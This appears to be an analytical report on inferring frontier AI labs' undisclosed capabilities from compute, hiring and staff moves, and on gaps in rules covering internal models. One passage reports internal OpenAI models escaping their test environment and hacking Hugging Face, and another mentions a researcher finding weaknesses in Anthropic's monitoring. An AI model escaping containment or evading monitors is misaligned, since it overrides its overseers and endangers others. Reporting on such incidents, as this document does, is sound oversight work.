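The images also contained clues about which buildings were running. Water vapor hung over one cooling tower, and some fans had colored ghosts around them, which meant they were turning. By August 2026, three of the four buildings seemed to be running.

Satellite images don't show which chips are inside the buildings, so Cottier and Bye assumed that each building held the chips Huawei had been selling four months before it opened. Epoch AI's database entry for the site, *Huawei Horinger* (2026), also allows for a report that only about 76% of racks in the area were occupied. The resulting estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. This would have used about 11% of all the Ascend 910C chips that Huawei had sold, which is plausible.

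Horinger is one of the largest AI data centers in China, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much compute. The gap in total national compute is smaller. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the American total at roughly seven times China's, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine times. The gap between chipmakers is wider. Somala and Bye (2026) expect Nvidia to produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

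China has more compute than Huawei's output suggests, partly because it has foreign chips, some smuggled. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists an estimate that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, is about eight times the capacity of Horinger and roughly a third of China's total. One clue came from trade records, in which China reported \$3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only \$0.6 billion of the corresponding exports.

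Even a perfect count of China's chips would not reveal which lab uses them. Horinger probably serves many customers, and the photographs don't show who they are.

### From chips to a trained model

Labs use chips to train new models, test ideas and run models for customers. Epoch AI found that most of their compute spending goes to experiments, with a smaller share going to final training runs. A sudden increase in chip purchases may only mean that a lab has more customers. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from \$9 billion to \$30 billion in the first three months of 2026, so it needed many more chips whether or not it was training a larger model.

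The total computation in a training run is:

$$C = N \times s \times u \times t$$

Here $N$ is the peak number of operations per second of all the lab's chips, $s$ is the share of them used for the run, $u$ is the fraction of peak speed those chips achieve, and $t$ is the length of the run in seconds. One H100-equivalent can do about $2 \times 10^{15}$ 8-bit operations per second. If OpenAI had used a tenth of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents for 90 days at 30% of peak speed, the run would have taken about $8 \times 10^{26}$ operations. These three assumptions are invented, and doubling the share would double the answer.

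Horinger has about 5% as much compute as OpenAI had. But if one developer could use the whole site for 90 days at the same 30% of peak speed, it could complete a run of about $4 \times 10^{26}$ operations, half the size of OpenAI's. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls have less effect on single training runs than on a country's whole AI ecosystem. This example illustrates why, since a country short of chips can still concentrate them on one model, leaving fewer for experiments and customers.

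The same amount of computation can also produce very different models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations and speculates that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many, although R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks. Epoch also thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. An outsider who ranked these models by training computation would have overrated xAI and underrated DeepSeek.

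### How the errors combine

Suppose an outsider knows a lab's chip stock to within a factor of 1.3, the share used for training to within a factor of 2, and the efficiency of its methods to within a factor of 3. Here, "within a factor of 2" means the true value has about a two-thirds chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. The three numbers are assumptions, but the first is close to the possible 30% error for OpenAI.

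The estimates multiply together, so their logarithms add. If the errors are unrelated, the combined factor $f$ is:

$$\ln f = \sqrt{(\ln 1.3)^2 + (\ln 2)^2 + (\ln 3)^2} = 1.33, \qquad f = 3.8$$

Converting a factor of 3.8 into months requires two more assumptions. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year. If better methods also make each operation three times as productive every year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and a factor of 3.8 is worth about six months of progress.

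| What the outsider learns exactly | Remaining uncertainty | In months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8 times | 6.4 |
| Chip stock | 3.7 times | 6.3 |
| Share used for training | 3.1 times | 5.5 |
| Efficiency of methods | 2.1 times | 3.6 |

Learning the exact number of chips hardly helps. Even if the stock were as uncertain as Horinger's, a factor of about 1.5 in these terms, the combined uncertainty would rise only to 3.9. More satellite images will therefore do little to show how good a model is. A single reliable report on how a lab divides its chips would help more.

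In the earlier model for reasoning from one lab to another, an outsider's uncertainty about lab B was 4.5 months before any news, and one rival's disclosure reduced it to 2.8. A compute estimate with an unrelated error of 6.4 months would reduce it to 3.7 on its own, and using both would reduce it to about 2.6. The gain from compute is small, but a compute estimate can reveal part of B's private component, which rivals' disclosures cannot.

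Compute is more useful for comparing labs than for judging how capable any one of them is. If the labs have all discovered similar methods that outsiders don't know about, outsiders will underestimate every lab by a similar factor, but their comparison of the labs will still be about right.

### When more for one lab means less for another

If a supplier has a fixed number of chips, its customers' shares have to add up to that total:

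$$C_A + C_B + C_{\text{others}} = T$$

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that xAI had agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic. The deal shifted about 300,000 H100-equivalents of compute from xAI to Anthropic. That was nearly half of what xAI had at the end of 2025, though xAI was also expanding Colossus 2.

News of a technical advance usually has the opposite effect. When OpenAI showed that reasoning models worked, outsiders had reason to raise their estimates of what every lab would soon be able to do. In the earlier model, a six-month surprise at lab A raised the estimate for B by 0.76 months for each month of surprise. The corresponding weight for chips is negative:

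$$w = -\frac{\mathrm{var}(C_B)}{\mathrm{var}(C_B) + \mathrm{var}(C_{\text{others}}) + \mathrm{var}(T)}$$

Each variance measures how unsure the outsider was beforehand, and the formula assumes that the errors are unrelated. Suppose four labs share a supplier, and the outsider knows the total exactly but is equally unsure about each lab's share. Then $w$ is −1/3. If lab A turns out to have 30,000 more chips than expected, the estimate for each of the other three should fall by 10,000.

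The adding-up constraint is much weaker when the total is uncertain. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation took three months, but 12 million if it took six. If the outsider's uncertainty is 300,000 for B's stock and 2 million each for the world total and everyone else's stock, $w$ is only about −0.01, so an extra 100,000 chips for A would lower the estimate for B by about 1,000. The constraint is therefore most useful for a single data center or supplier.

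A surprising purchase can even be good news for everyone, if it means chipmakers have produced more than outsiders thought. As with the department stores, whether the news is good or bad depends on the reason for the purchase.

Heavy buying by one lab can also raise prices for other labs, even if they use different suppliers. Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause of the 30% rise in chip rental prices in 2026. A lab with a fixed budget could rent 23% fewer chips after that rise.

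Some suppliers are also competitors. Anthropic rents computing capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all develop their own AI. Forlini reports that Anthropic warns in its filing that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". If Google rents Anthropic more chips than outsiders expected, DeepMind may have fewer.

The constraint will tighten if the leading labs keep growing faster than supply. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The computing power of new chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Epoch AI imagines two leading labs that together start with 20% of the world's compute and increase their share by a third each year. They would have about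 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. By then, either lab could grow faster than the total only by taking chips from the other or from the few users left.

### How labs with a tenth of the compute keep up

If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a lab with methods as good as its rivals' but a tenth of their compute should be about 11 months behind. Chinese labs have done better than that. Raschka estimated that the best Chinese open-weight model trailed the best public closed models by about three months in December 2026, while Freedom Frequency puts the Chinese labs six to nine months behind the American ones.

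Copying and distillation probably explain much of the difference. If they cut the compute a lab needs by a factor of three, the remaining disadvantage amounts to about six months, which is in the middle of the published estimates. Scarcity may also lead labs to risk trying unusual methods that save compute, since a failed experiment wastes fewer resources when the training run is small.

Epoch AI nevertheless considers compute the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. A lab with more compute can test more ideas, and some improvements, such as the transformer design behind modern language models, save more compute in larger training runs. Labs with plenty of compute developed reasoning models and the scaling laws. They can also copy ideas from labs with less compute, especially when those labs publish their models. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu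 still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying other labs hasn't spared them the cost of research. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening".

Parrack argues that compute will matter more as AI does more of the research. A lab with nine times as many chips could then run many more AI researchers and experiments at once, which he considers a greater advantage than a few months' lead in methods. The evidence so far can't settle this forecast. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that the capability gap between the two countries has stayed about the same because the compute gap has too. A stable lag fits the view that compute determines who leads, but a better test would be whether the lag changes when the compute gap changes a lot.

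### Size, dates and skills

A chip count puts a firm upper limit on the size of a training run, because a lab cannot use more chips than it has. At full speed, Horinger could perform about $1.2 \times 10^{27}$ operations in 90 days. If someone claimed to have trained a model there with $10^{28}$ operations in that time, an outsider could reject the claim without knowing the developer's methods. The chip count also limits how many copies of a model a lab can run at once.

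Purchases also help estimate when a new model could be ready. New chips take between a few weeks and about four months to install, and a large training run takes perhaps three months more, so a model that depends on chips sold in January is unlikely to exist before May and may not exist until August. Construction gives earlier warning, because buildings at Horinger have taken about two years from the start of the outer shell to full operation. Epoch AI expects the one under construction there in August 2026 to open in February 2028.

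But a lab can get compute faster by renting a data center that is already running, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1. It can also move chips from serving customers to training a model, which satellite images won't show.

Compute is a poor guide to specific skills. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof cost millions of dollars, but Anthropic was spending about \$2.6 million an hour on compute in the second quarter of 2026. A \$5 million attempt would have used about two hours of that spending, so the cost alone could not rule out any leading lab. The labs' skills also don't match the size of their chip stocks. In May 2026, Epoch AI thought DeepMind was behind OpenAI and Anthropic at agentic coding, although Google owned more chips than anyone. Anthropic probably had less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, but three months later it had a model it believed was far ahead of all others at hacking.

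## What hiring and staff moves reveal

Job advertisements sometimes show what a lab is working on, which chip counts can't. To attract the right people, a lab has to describe the work fairly accurately, and its rivals can read the advertisement too. People who move between labs also take knowledge with them, which makes the labs more alike.

### Plans and bottlenecks

Job postings are most useful for learning what a lab plans to do and what it is short of. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, examined the openings at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. They found that OpenAI and Anthropic were hiring for sales more than for anything else:

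| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Helping customers adopt AI (part of sales), a year earlier | 5% | 11% |
| Helping customers adopt AI (part of sales), March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Denain and Hutcheson infer from the growth in adoption roles that customers were struggling to make full use of the labs' products. This is reasonable, because companies usually hire people to solve problems they actually have.

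The labs also differed in how they got computing power and data. OpenAI had 21 openings related to designing its own chips, while Anthropic had none. Anthropic was hiring people to supervise the outside firms that design and build its data centers, lawyers to negotiate the contracts, and staff to build simulated environments in which models could practice long tasks. xAI had 27 openings for work on human-labeled data. The other three labs also use such data but had no dedicated roles for labelers, because they tend to outsource the work or hire less visibly. So although a vacancy is good evidence of a plan, the lack of one may only mean that the lab pays someone else to do the work.

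Denain and Hutcheson warn that postings describe the jobs a company wants to fill, not the staff it has. A team with 20 openings could be large and growing, or might not exist yet. One posting for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten or none. OpenAI's 21 chip roles were about 3% of its openings, so it had roughly 700 in total. About 50 of those were in research, and they could bring in anywhere from no researchers to several hundred.

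The number of research jobs a lab advertises can also rise while their share of its openings falls. If a lab's openings double while research drops from 10% of them to 7%, it is advertising 40% more research jobs than before.

*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covers DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai (also called Zhipu), ByteDance and Alibaba. ByteDance was looking for an engineer to make its models run faster using CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, which is strong evidence that it still ran them on Nvidia chips. In another posting, ByteDance favored applicants who knew the Chinese chips made by Huawei (Ascend) or Cambricon. Z.ai told applicants that it had trained GLM-Image, a 16-billion-parameter image model, entirely on Chinese chips, but Wu and colleagues think the company's largest models are probably 10 to 100 times bigger. Their best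 guess is that Chinese labs often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones. The postings can't confirm this because they list kinds of chip but not quantities.

DeepSeek advertised a data center job in Inner Mongolia, and MiniMax and Moonshot were also hiring for their own data centers. Postings like these can connect a lab with a place, which satellite photographs usually can't. Wu and colleagues don't link the DeepSeek job to Huawei's Horinger campus in the same region, however. They found nothing about renting foreign cloud computing, a loophole in American export controls, but a lab that used the loophole would have little reason to advertise it.

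Some of the other findings can be checked against company accounts. Most of Z.ai's sales openings were for selling to businesses, and 73.7% of its 2025 revenue came from running models on its customers' own infrastructure. MiniMax's sales openings were mostly in marketing, and about 70% of its revenue came from consumer products. It was also hiring in San Francisco, London, Tokyo and eight other places outside mainland China, and it earned 73% of its revenue internationally, compared with 9.8% for Z.ai. The postings matched the businesses well, but the accounts were already public, so this wasn't a blind test.

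### Products that later appeared

Job postings are a fairly good guide to products in development. On June 24, 2026, three months after Denain and Hutcheson published their count of chip roles, OpenAI and the chipmaker Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for running language models. But OpenAI's work on chips was already public, because the two companies had announced their partnership in October 2025, according to 智东西's *突发！OpenAI芯片元老加入Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese news report.

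OpenAI's 15 openings for a consumer device were more detailed. One engineer would build imaging systems for a portable, battery-powered product, and another would get AI models to run on the device itself. Denain and Hutcheson concluded that OpenAI was making something like a portable device with a camera and its own AI chip. In July, *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of a smart speaker with a camera and a rechargeable battery, which owners could carry from room to room. The postings had pointed to the right hardware, but they hadn't shown that the device would have no screen or that it would have moving parts meant to make it seem alive.

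However, MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) had passed on a report of the speaker on February 20, before Denain and Hutcheson collected their data. Someone who already knew what to look for would have found the postings easier to interpret. According to Mendes's *OpenAI hardware timeline unchanged after Apple lawsuit* (2026), OpenAI planned as of July to unveil the device in 2026 and release it in 2027.

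Anthropic's chip plans show how quickly evidence from missing job ads can go out of date. Denain and Hutcheson wrote in March that the company was not developing its own chips. On April 10, Reuters' *Anthropic weighs building its own AI chips, sources say* (2026) reported that it was exploring the idea but had no dedicated team. By August 5, Anthropic had confirmed that it was building one, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026), and it was advertising for engineers. The March count was probably right, but a prediction of Anthropic's strategy for the rest of the year based on it would have been wrong within five months.

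A staff move gave an earlier clue than the job advertisements did. On June 7, Clive Chan, the second person OpenAI had hired for its hardware team, announced that he had joined Anthropic. He wrote that he couldn't shake the urge to climb a new mountain from the bottom again. In hindsight, his move looks like a hint that Anthropic was starting its own chip project, but engineers change jobs for many reasons, and most such moves aren't followed by a new product.

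### Why vacancies say little about current models

Job postings are a poor guide to what a lab's models can already do. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter article, shows how misleading they can be. The writer counted only seven research openings at OpenAI and 31 for product engineers. They suggested that OpenAI's research teams might be full, that it might be hiring researchers privately, or that its research phase might be over, and thought the product openings favored the last explanation. But in September and October 2026, OpenAI's unreleased models solved the Navier–Stokes problem and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

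The newsletter's figures also differ from Epoch AI's. The newsletter put sales at about 40% of openings at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and found chip and hardware roles only at DeepMind. But its writer had noticed OpenAI hiring camera engineers, so the newsletter probably counted OpenAI's hardware roles under another heading. The two counts may cover different months, but some of the disagreement must come from how people sort job titles.

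Even a perfect count of job openings would have helped little. In March, research made up a larger share of openings at Anthropic than at OpenAI, but both labs refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. The experience labs ask for is no better a guide. Wu and colleagues found that American labs asked for an average of 5.5 years and Chinese labs for 1.6, yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only months. Part of the gap in experience comes from counting jobs for new graduates as requiring none. Among postings that gave a figure, the Chinese average was 3.4 years.

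A job advertisement is evidence about the models a lab hopes to build. A researcher who answers one in March may not start until summer, and a large training run takes months more, so the lab's current models are the work of people it hired earlier.

### Where researchers go

People who change labs affect how much one lab's results reveal about another's. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) explains that the most sought-after researchers have knowledge that isn't in papers or code, including which ideas are worth pursuing and how to run very large experiments. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic the same week, and two more AlphaFold researchers soon followed him.

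The best figures on such moves come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that 25% of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki may have missed people who share little about their work online, some of whom may work on the most secret projects.

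DeepMind was still hiring about two people for every one who left, down from 12 in 2023. OpenAI's ratio in 2025 was 5.7 to 1 and Anthropic's was 22 to 1. These ratios mostly reflect growth, so they are a poor measure of where researchers would rather work. If two labs each lose a tenth of their researchers in a year, the one that grows by 10% will hire two people for every one who leaves, and the one that doubles in size will hire eleven.

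DeepMind probably gained specialists in language models and multimodal systems, even though Zeki reported a "net loss" in those fields. These specialists were 19.2% of the people who left and 15.6% of those who joined, but two people joined for each one who left. At that ratio, about 31 specialists joined for every 19 who left. Their share of DeepMind's staff may still have fallen.

More engineers seem to have joined Anthropic from rival labs than have left it for those labs. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. The ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1. If people take useful knowledge with them, Anthropic has learned more about its rivals' methods than they have about its own. A breakthrough at DeepMind should then be better evidence of what Anthropic can do than a breakthrough at Anthropic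 would be for DeepMind.

Staff moves affect rival labs differently from chip deals. When xAI rented a data center to Anthropic, it lost the use of every chip that Anthropic gained. When a researcher leaves DeepMind, the lab loses that person's judgment but keeps the code, the records of experiments and colleagues who know the same methods. So a staff move can raise the estimate of one lab's capabilities more than it lowers the estimate of the other's.

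Labs try to limit what departing staff can take to competitors. Fortune (2025) mentions very high pay and strict noncompete agreements, which delay when a person can join a competitor. DeepMind also introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers, and Nolan cites Zeki's view that the tighter rules may have made the lab less attractive to researchers. If so, more researchers may have left and taken DeepMind's ideas with them, even as the embargo slowed the spread of those ideas through papers.

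Employees who change jobs can take documents as well as ideas. In a court filing described by MacRumors' *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Showed Its Device Plans to Apple* (2026), OpenAI accused a former employee of sending over a hundred confidential files to personal accounts and giving sensitive product information to Apple. The employee had come from Apple and returned there after six months. Apple was already suing OpenAI over Apple's trade secrets. These are allegations, and they concern devices, but they show how one employee might carry secrets in both directions.

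### How quickly secrets spread

*How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (Mansfield, 1985) used data from 100 American firms to measure how quickly companies' technical secrets reached their rivals. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop something within about 12 to 18 months. They generally had details of how a new product or process worked within about a year.

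OpenAI's reasoning method roughly fits this range. DeepSeek released R1 at least 14 months after OpenAI had the method, though DeepSeek may have learned what it needed from the public preview of o1. The leading American labs usually follow one another within six months, so secrets may not last as long now as they did in Mansfield's day.

A company can also know about a method without being able to use it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measured how long companies took to cite one another's work and found a typical lag of 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These lags are longer than Mansfield's partly because a company has to do and publish its own work before it can cite anyone else's.

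The speed of leaks can be added to the earlier model for reasoning from one lab to another. Suppose a fraction $d$ of a lab's private advantage leaks away each month, while new private discoveries and setbacks, $\varepsilon$, keep arriving:

$$u_{t+1} = (1-d)\,u_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

In the long run, the variance of the private component settles at:

$$\mathrm{var}(u) = \frac{\mathrm{var}(\varepsilon)}{1-(1-d)^2}$$

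The middle of Mansfield's range for development decisions is 15 months. If secrets last that long on average, $d$ is 1/15. Suppose this gives $u$ a standard deviation of 4 months. If secrets lasted five months instead, the standard deviation would fall to 2.4 months. With the earlier assumptions about the other sources of uncertainty, the weight on a rival's news would then rise from 0.48 to 0.70. A six-month surprise at lab A would raise the estimate for lab B by 4.2 months instead of 2.9.

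A recruit's inside information may be useful only briefly. Shlegeris estimated that an insider's knowledge gives about two and a half months of foresight, so much of what new employees know about unreleased models could be public by the time they settle in. Their good judgment about which experiments to run probably stays useful for longer.

### When AI does some of the research

A lab may hire fewer researchers because it is doing less research or because AI is doing more of the work. OpenAI took nine months to get Jalapeño from design to production, and credits its own models with speeding up the work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude's Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering* put Anthropic's chip team at 15 people in November 2026, and reported that they were using Claude for engineering and design. An outsider who judged either project by team size could easily underestimate it.

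So far, the labs have automated research and hired more people at the same time. According to Nolan, research and engineering staff grew by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic, compared with 27% at DeepMind. Axios notes that companies were placing extraordinary value on the few people who know how to direct research, even as they raced to automate it. If a lab later cuts its research openings while devoting more computing power to experiments, automation is a more likely explanation than a retreat from research.

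## What oversight and forecasting can rest on these inferences

An outsider who puts the chance that lab B has some dangerous ability at 15% still has to decide what to do about it, which depends on how costly each kind of mistake would be. Let $p$ be the probability that B has the ability. Let $C$ be the cost of acting if B doesn't have it, and $L$ the extra harm from failing to act if B does. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)C$, and doing nothing has an expected cost of $pL$, so acting is better when:

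$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If failing to act would be nine times as bad as acting needlessly, a regulator should act whenever the probability that lab B has the ability is above 10%, even if lab B probably doesn't have it.

The two costs vary by action. A written question takes a few days of a lab's staff time, while a needless delay to a release could lose the lab customers and investors. The ratios in this table are invented, except the last, which comes from the English jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

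| Action | Cost of failing to act, compared with acting needlessly | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the lab a question | 99 times as much | 1% |
| Require outside tests | 9 times as much | 10% |
| Delay a release | The same | 50% |
| Fine the lab | A tenth as much | 91% |

In the earlier model, after good news from lab A, the chance that lab B was at least five months ahead of expectations was 44%, or 15% if A had announced because it was the leader. With either figure, a regulator would ask questions and require tests but not delay a release, so it wouldn't need to know which figure was right.

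These inferences are a poor basis for fines. Having a capable model is not usually an offense. A regulator fines a lab for something it did, such as hiding an accident, and a rival's published proof is not evidence of that. If the regulator based a fine on what other labs had achieved, a lab couldn't avoid it by behaving well.

A truthful answer lets the regulator avoid the mistake it would otherwise risk, so the answer is worth the smaller of $pL$ and $(1-p)C$. Suppose $C$ is \$10 million and $L$ is \$90 million. The answer is worth \$9 million if the regulator's estimate is 10%, but only about \$1 million if it is 1% or 90%. Questions are most useful when the estimate is close to the threshold for more drastic action.

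Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait. A law that is hard to repeal has a higher $C$ than a temporary measure, so weak evidence may justify the temporary measure but not the law.

### The missile gap

Overestimating a rival can also do harm, as the American "missile gap" of the late 1950s shows. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In a National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958, US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. Many Americans concluded that their country was falling dangerously behind, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960.

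The analysts had good evidence that the missile worked, because they could track its test flights. They had much less evidence of how many the Soviet Union was building, so they relied heavily on what its factories could produce. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged high estimates by boasting in 1959 that one factory had made 250 missiles in a year. American U-2 spy planes found no missile bases away from the test range, but they had photographed too little of the country to rule them out. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, tended to give the highest estimates.

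In August 1960 the United States recovered the first film from its Corona spy satellites, which could photograph far more of the Soviet Union than the U-2 had. The Soviet missile was so large that it had to travel by rail, so analysts could look for bases along the railway lines. By September 1961 they had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians usually put the true number lower, at about four, and the missile gap was in America's favor.

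The analysts correctly judged what the Soviet Union could build but overestimated what it had built. The missile was expensive and awkward to launch, so Soviet leaders built only a few and waited for a better design. Someone who infers a lab's models from its chips can make the same mistake, because a lab with enough chips for an enormous training run may have used them for something else.

In early 1961, before the photographs settled the question, Kennedy asked Congress to speed up the Polaris and Minuteman missile programs. The false estimate explains at most part of the American buildup, which continued after analysts had corrected it, but it shows why $C$ should include the effect on a race. If a lab cuts its safety tests short because it overestimates a rival, the rival may respond by doing the same. OpenAI's attempt on the Millennium problems in September 2026 also began with an exaggerated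 rumor about a competitor.

### What labs have to report now

AI has no equivalent of the Corona spy satellites, because a satellite can photograph a data center but not the models inside it. Regulators depend on what labs tell them. *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (Chip Dispatch, 2026) reports that, as of early December 2026, California's SB 53 was in force and similar laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect in 2027.

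| Rules | Start | What regulators learn about internal models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | August 2025 | A general description of the lab's safety process, and serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months, and some incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Similar summaries, and incidents within 72 hours |

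SB 53's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue of at least \$500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps make biological weapons or escapes human control (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. According to the text published by CounselStack, these summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer proposes.

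According to an analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers made these summaries confidential and removed the internal assessments from the bill's public disclosure rules. So the law may help state officials, but forecasters still have to infer the labs' undisclosed capabilities.

The law's incident reports also missed a case in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that neither this incident nor similar ones at Anthropic and Meta triggered SB 53. The public learned of them because the companies disclosed them voluntarily. A regulator who took the lack of mandatory reports as a sign that internal models were harmless would have been wrong.

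New York's law will add a register of developers. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers must register by January 1 and that the state has already created a team to enforce the law. Fines can reach \$1 million for a first violation and \$3 million for later ones. These sums are small for companies that spend billions on computing, so the reports will probably depend more on the labs' concern for their reputations than on the fines.

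The European rules are harder to interpret. They cover AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that this includes most models that labs use for commercial work inside the EU. An exemption for systems built solely for scientific research shouldn't cover a model that helps develop the next product. But the Code of Practice requires a detailed report on a model's capabilities only when the developer places it on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mainly receive the developer's general safety framework.

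However, another passage in the Act treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. If this applies to systems that only the developer uses, the detailed report should be due for them too. According to the paper, the boundaries remain untested.

### What the rules leave out

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* compared the rules as they stood in January 2026 and found three gaps. The first is uncertainty about which uses the rules cover. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a lab to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. A lab could let a model spread from one research team to another without deciding that its use had become extensive.

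Labs also update their internal models more often than they report on them. The paper gives the example of a lab that assesses a model in January, then retrains it daily in February while connecting it to more tools. By March the model may be much more capable, yet the lab may have judged each change too small to disclose. The European code calls for a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially. This suits the problem better than a fixed date, but the developer still decides what is material.

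Regulators still can't check what they receive. Californian officials get a summary without the test data behind it. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a lab's code, training data and model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. But officials would first have to know which company to ask, and an internal model has no customers or complaints to alert them. New York's register will list developers, but not the models they are using.

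Indirect evidence can help a regulator decide what to ask labs. If lab A announces that its model can find serious flaws in software, the regulator has good reason to ask labs B and C whether theirs can too. It also has reason to question a lab that rents a new data center and stops publishing on a subject it used to cover every month. Asking requires little evidence, so the regulator doesn't need to be confident that the lab has an undisclosed capability.

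For comparison, American nuclear inspectors work inside power stations and see monitoring data as it arrives, and drug companies must submit their trial plans before they begin. California may move in this direction. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations for independent testing throughout training and development, more openness about automated AI research, and a power to order emergency shutdowns. These are not yet law, but the state has enacted a framework for approving organizations that assess AI systems and a register of AI auditors, both of which mandatory testing would need.

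New York is considering a second RAISE Act with independent audits and more scrutiny of models in development, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). A draft US Senate bill could override the state laws altogether. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would also let the federal government block unsafe models.

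### What direct disclosure would replace

Charnock and colleagues want labs to report their internal models' benchmark scores after every major update, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. They suggest RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering. Labs would also report how long the models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

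Such reports would replace the weakest inferences. In the earlier model, even unlimited news from rivals left two months of uncertainty about lab B. One honest report from B, with the same one-month error the model assumed for A's, would reduce that to about one month. Outsiders would no longer have to guess B's private component from chip orders or job advertisements.

The 90-day limit would matter most for models that a lab doesn't intend to release. If reports came only every 90 days, a model that entered internal use on a random day would be reported 45 days later on average. Anthropic took about that long to publish Mythos Preview's test results anyway. It had no plan to release Model 2, so a deadline would have limited its choice of when to tell outsiders about that model. The requirement to report major updates would often make labs report sooner, but they would have to agree on what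 counts as major.

If labs won't answer every question, Charnock and colleagues would give priority to four. These cover safety measures, human review of the training process, which worrying behaviors the lab monitors, and how its internal models differ from public ones in important fields. Leaving out benchmark scores is reasonable for preventing accidents, but forecasters would lose the figures that are easiest to compare between labs. The best models are also close to the maximum score on these benchmarks, so a lab that reported scores might have to change tests every year or two, which would interrupt the series of scores.

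Even a complete report can be wrong, and labs can't report abilities they haven't discovered. Outside testers can help with both problems. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk report. Charnock and colleagues describe how a METR researcher, David Rein, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses. A written summary to a regulator would not have revealed weaknesses that Anthropic didn't know about.

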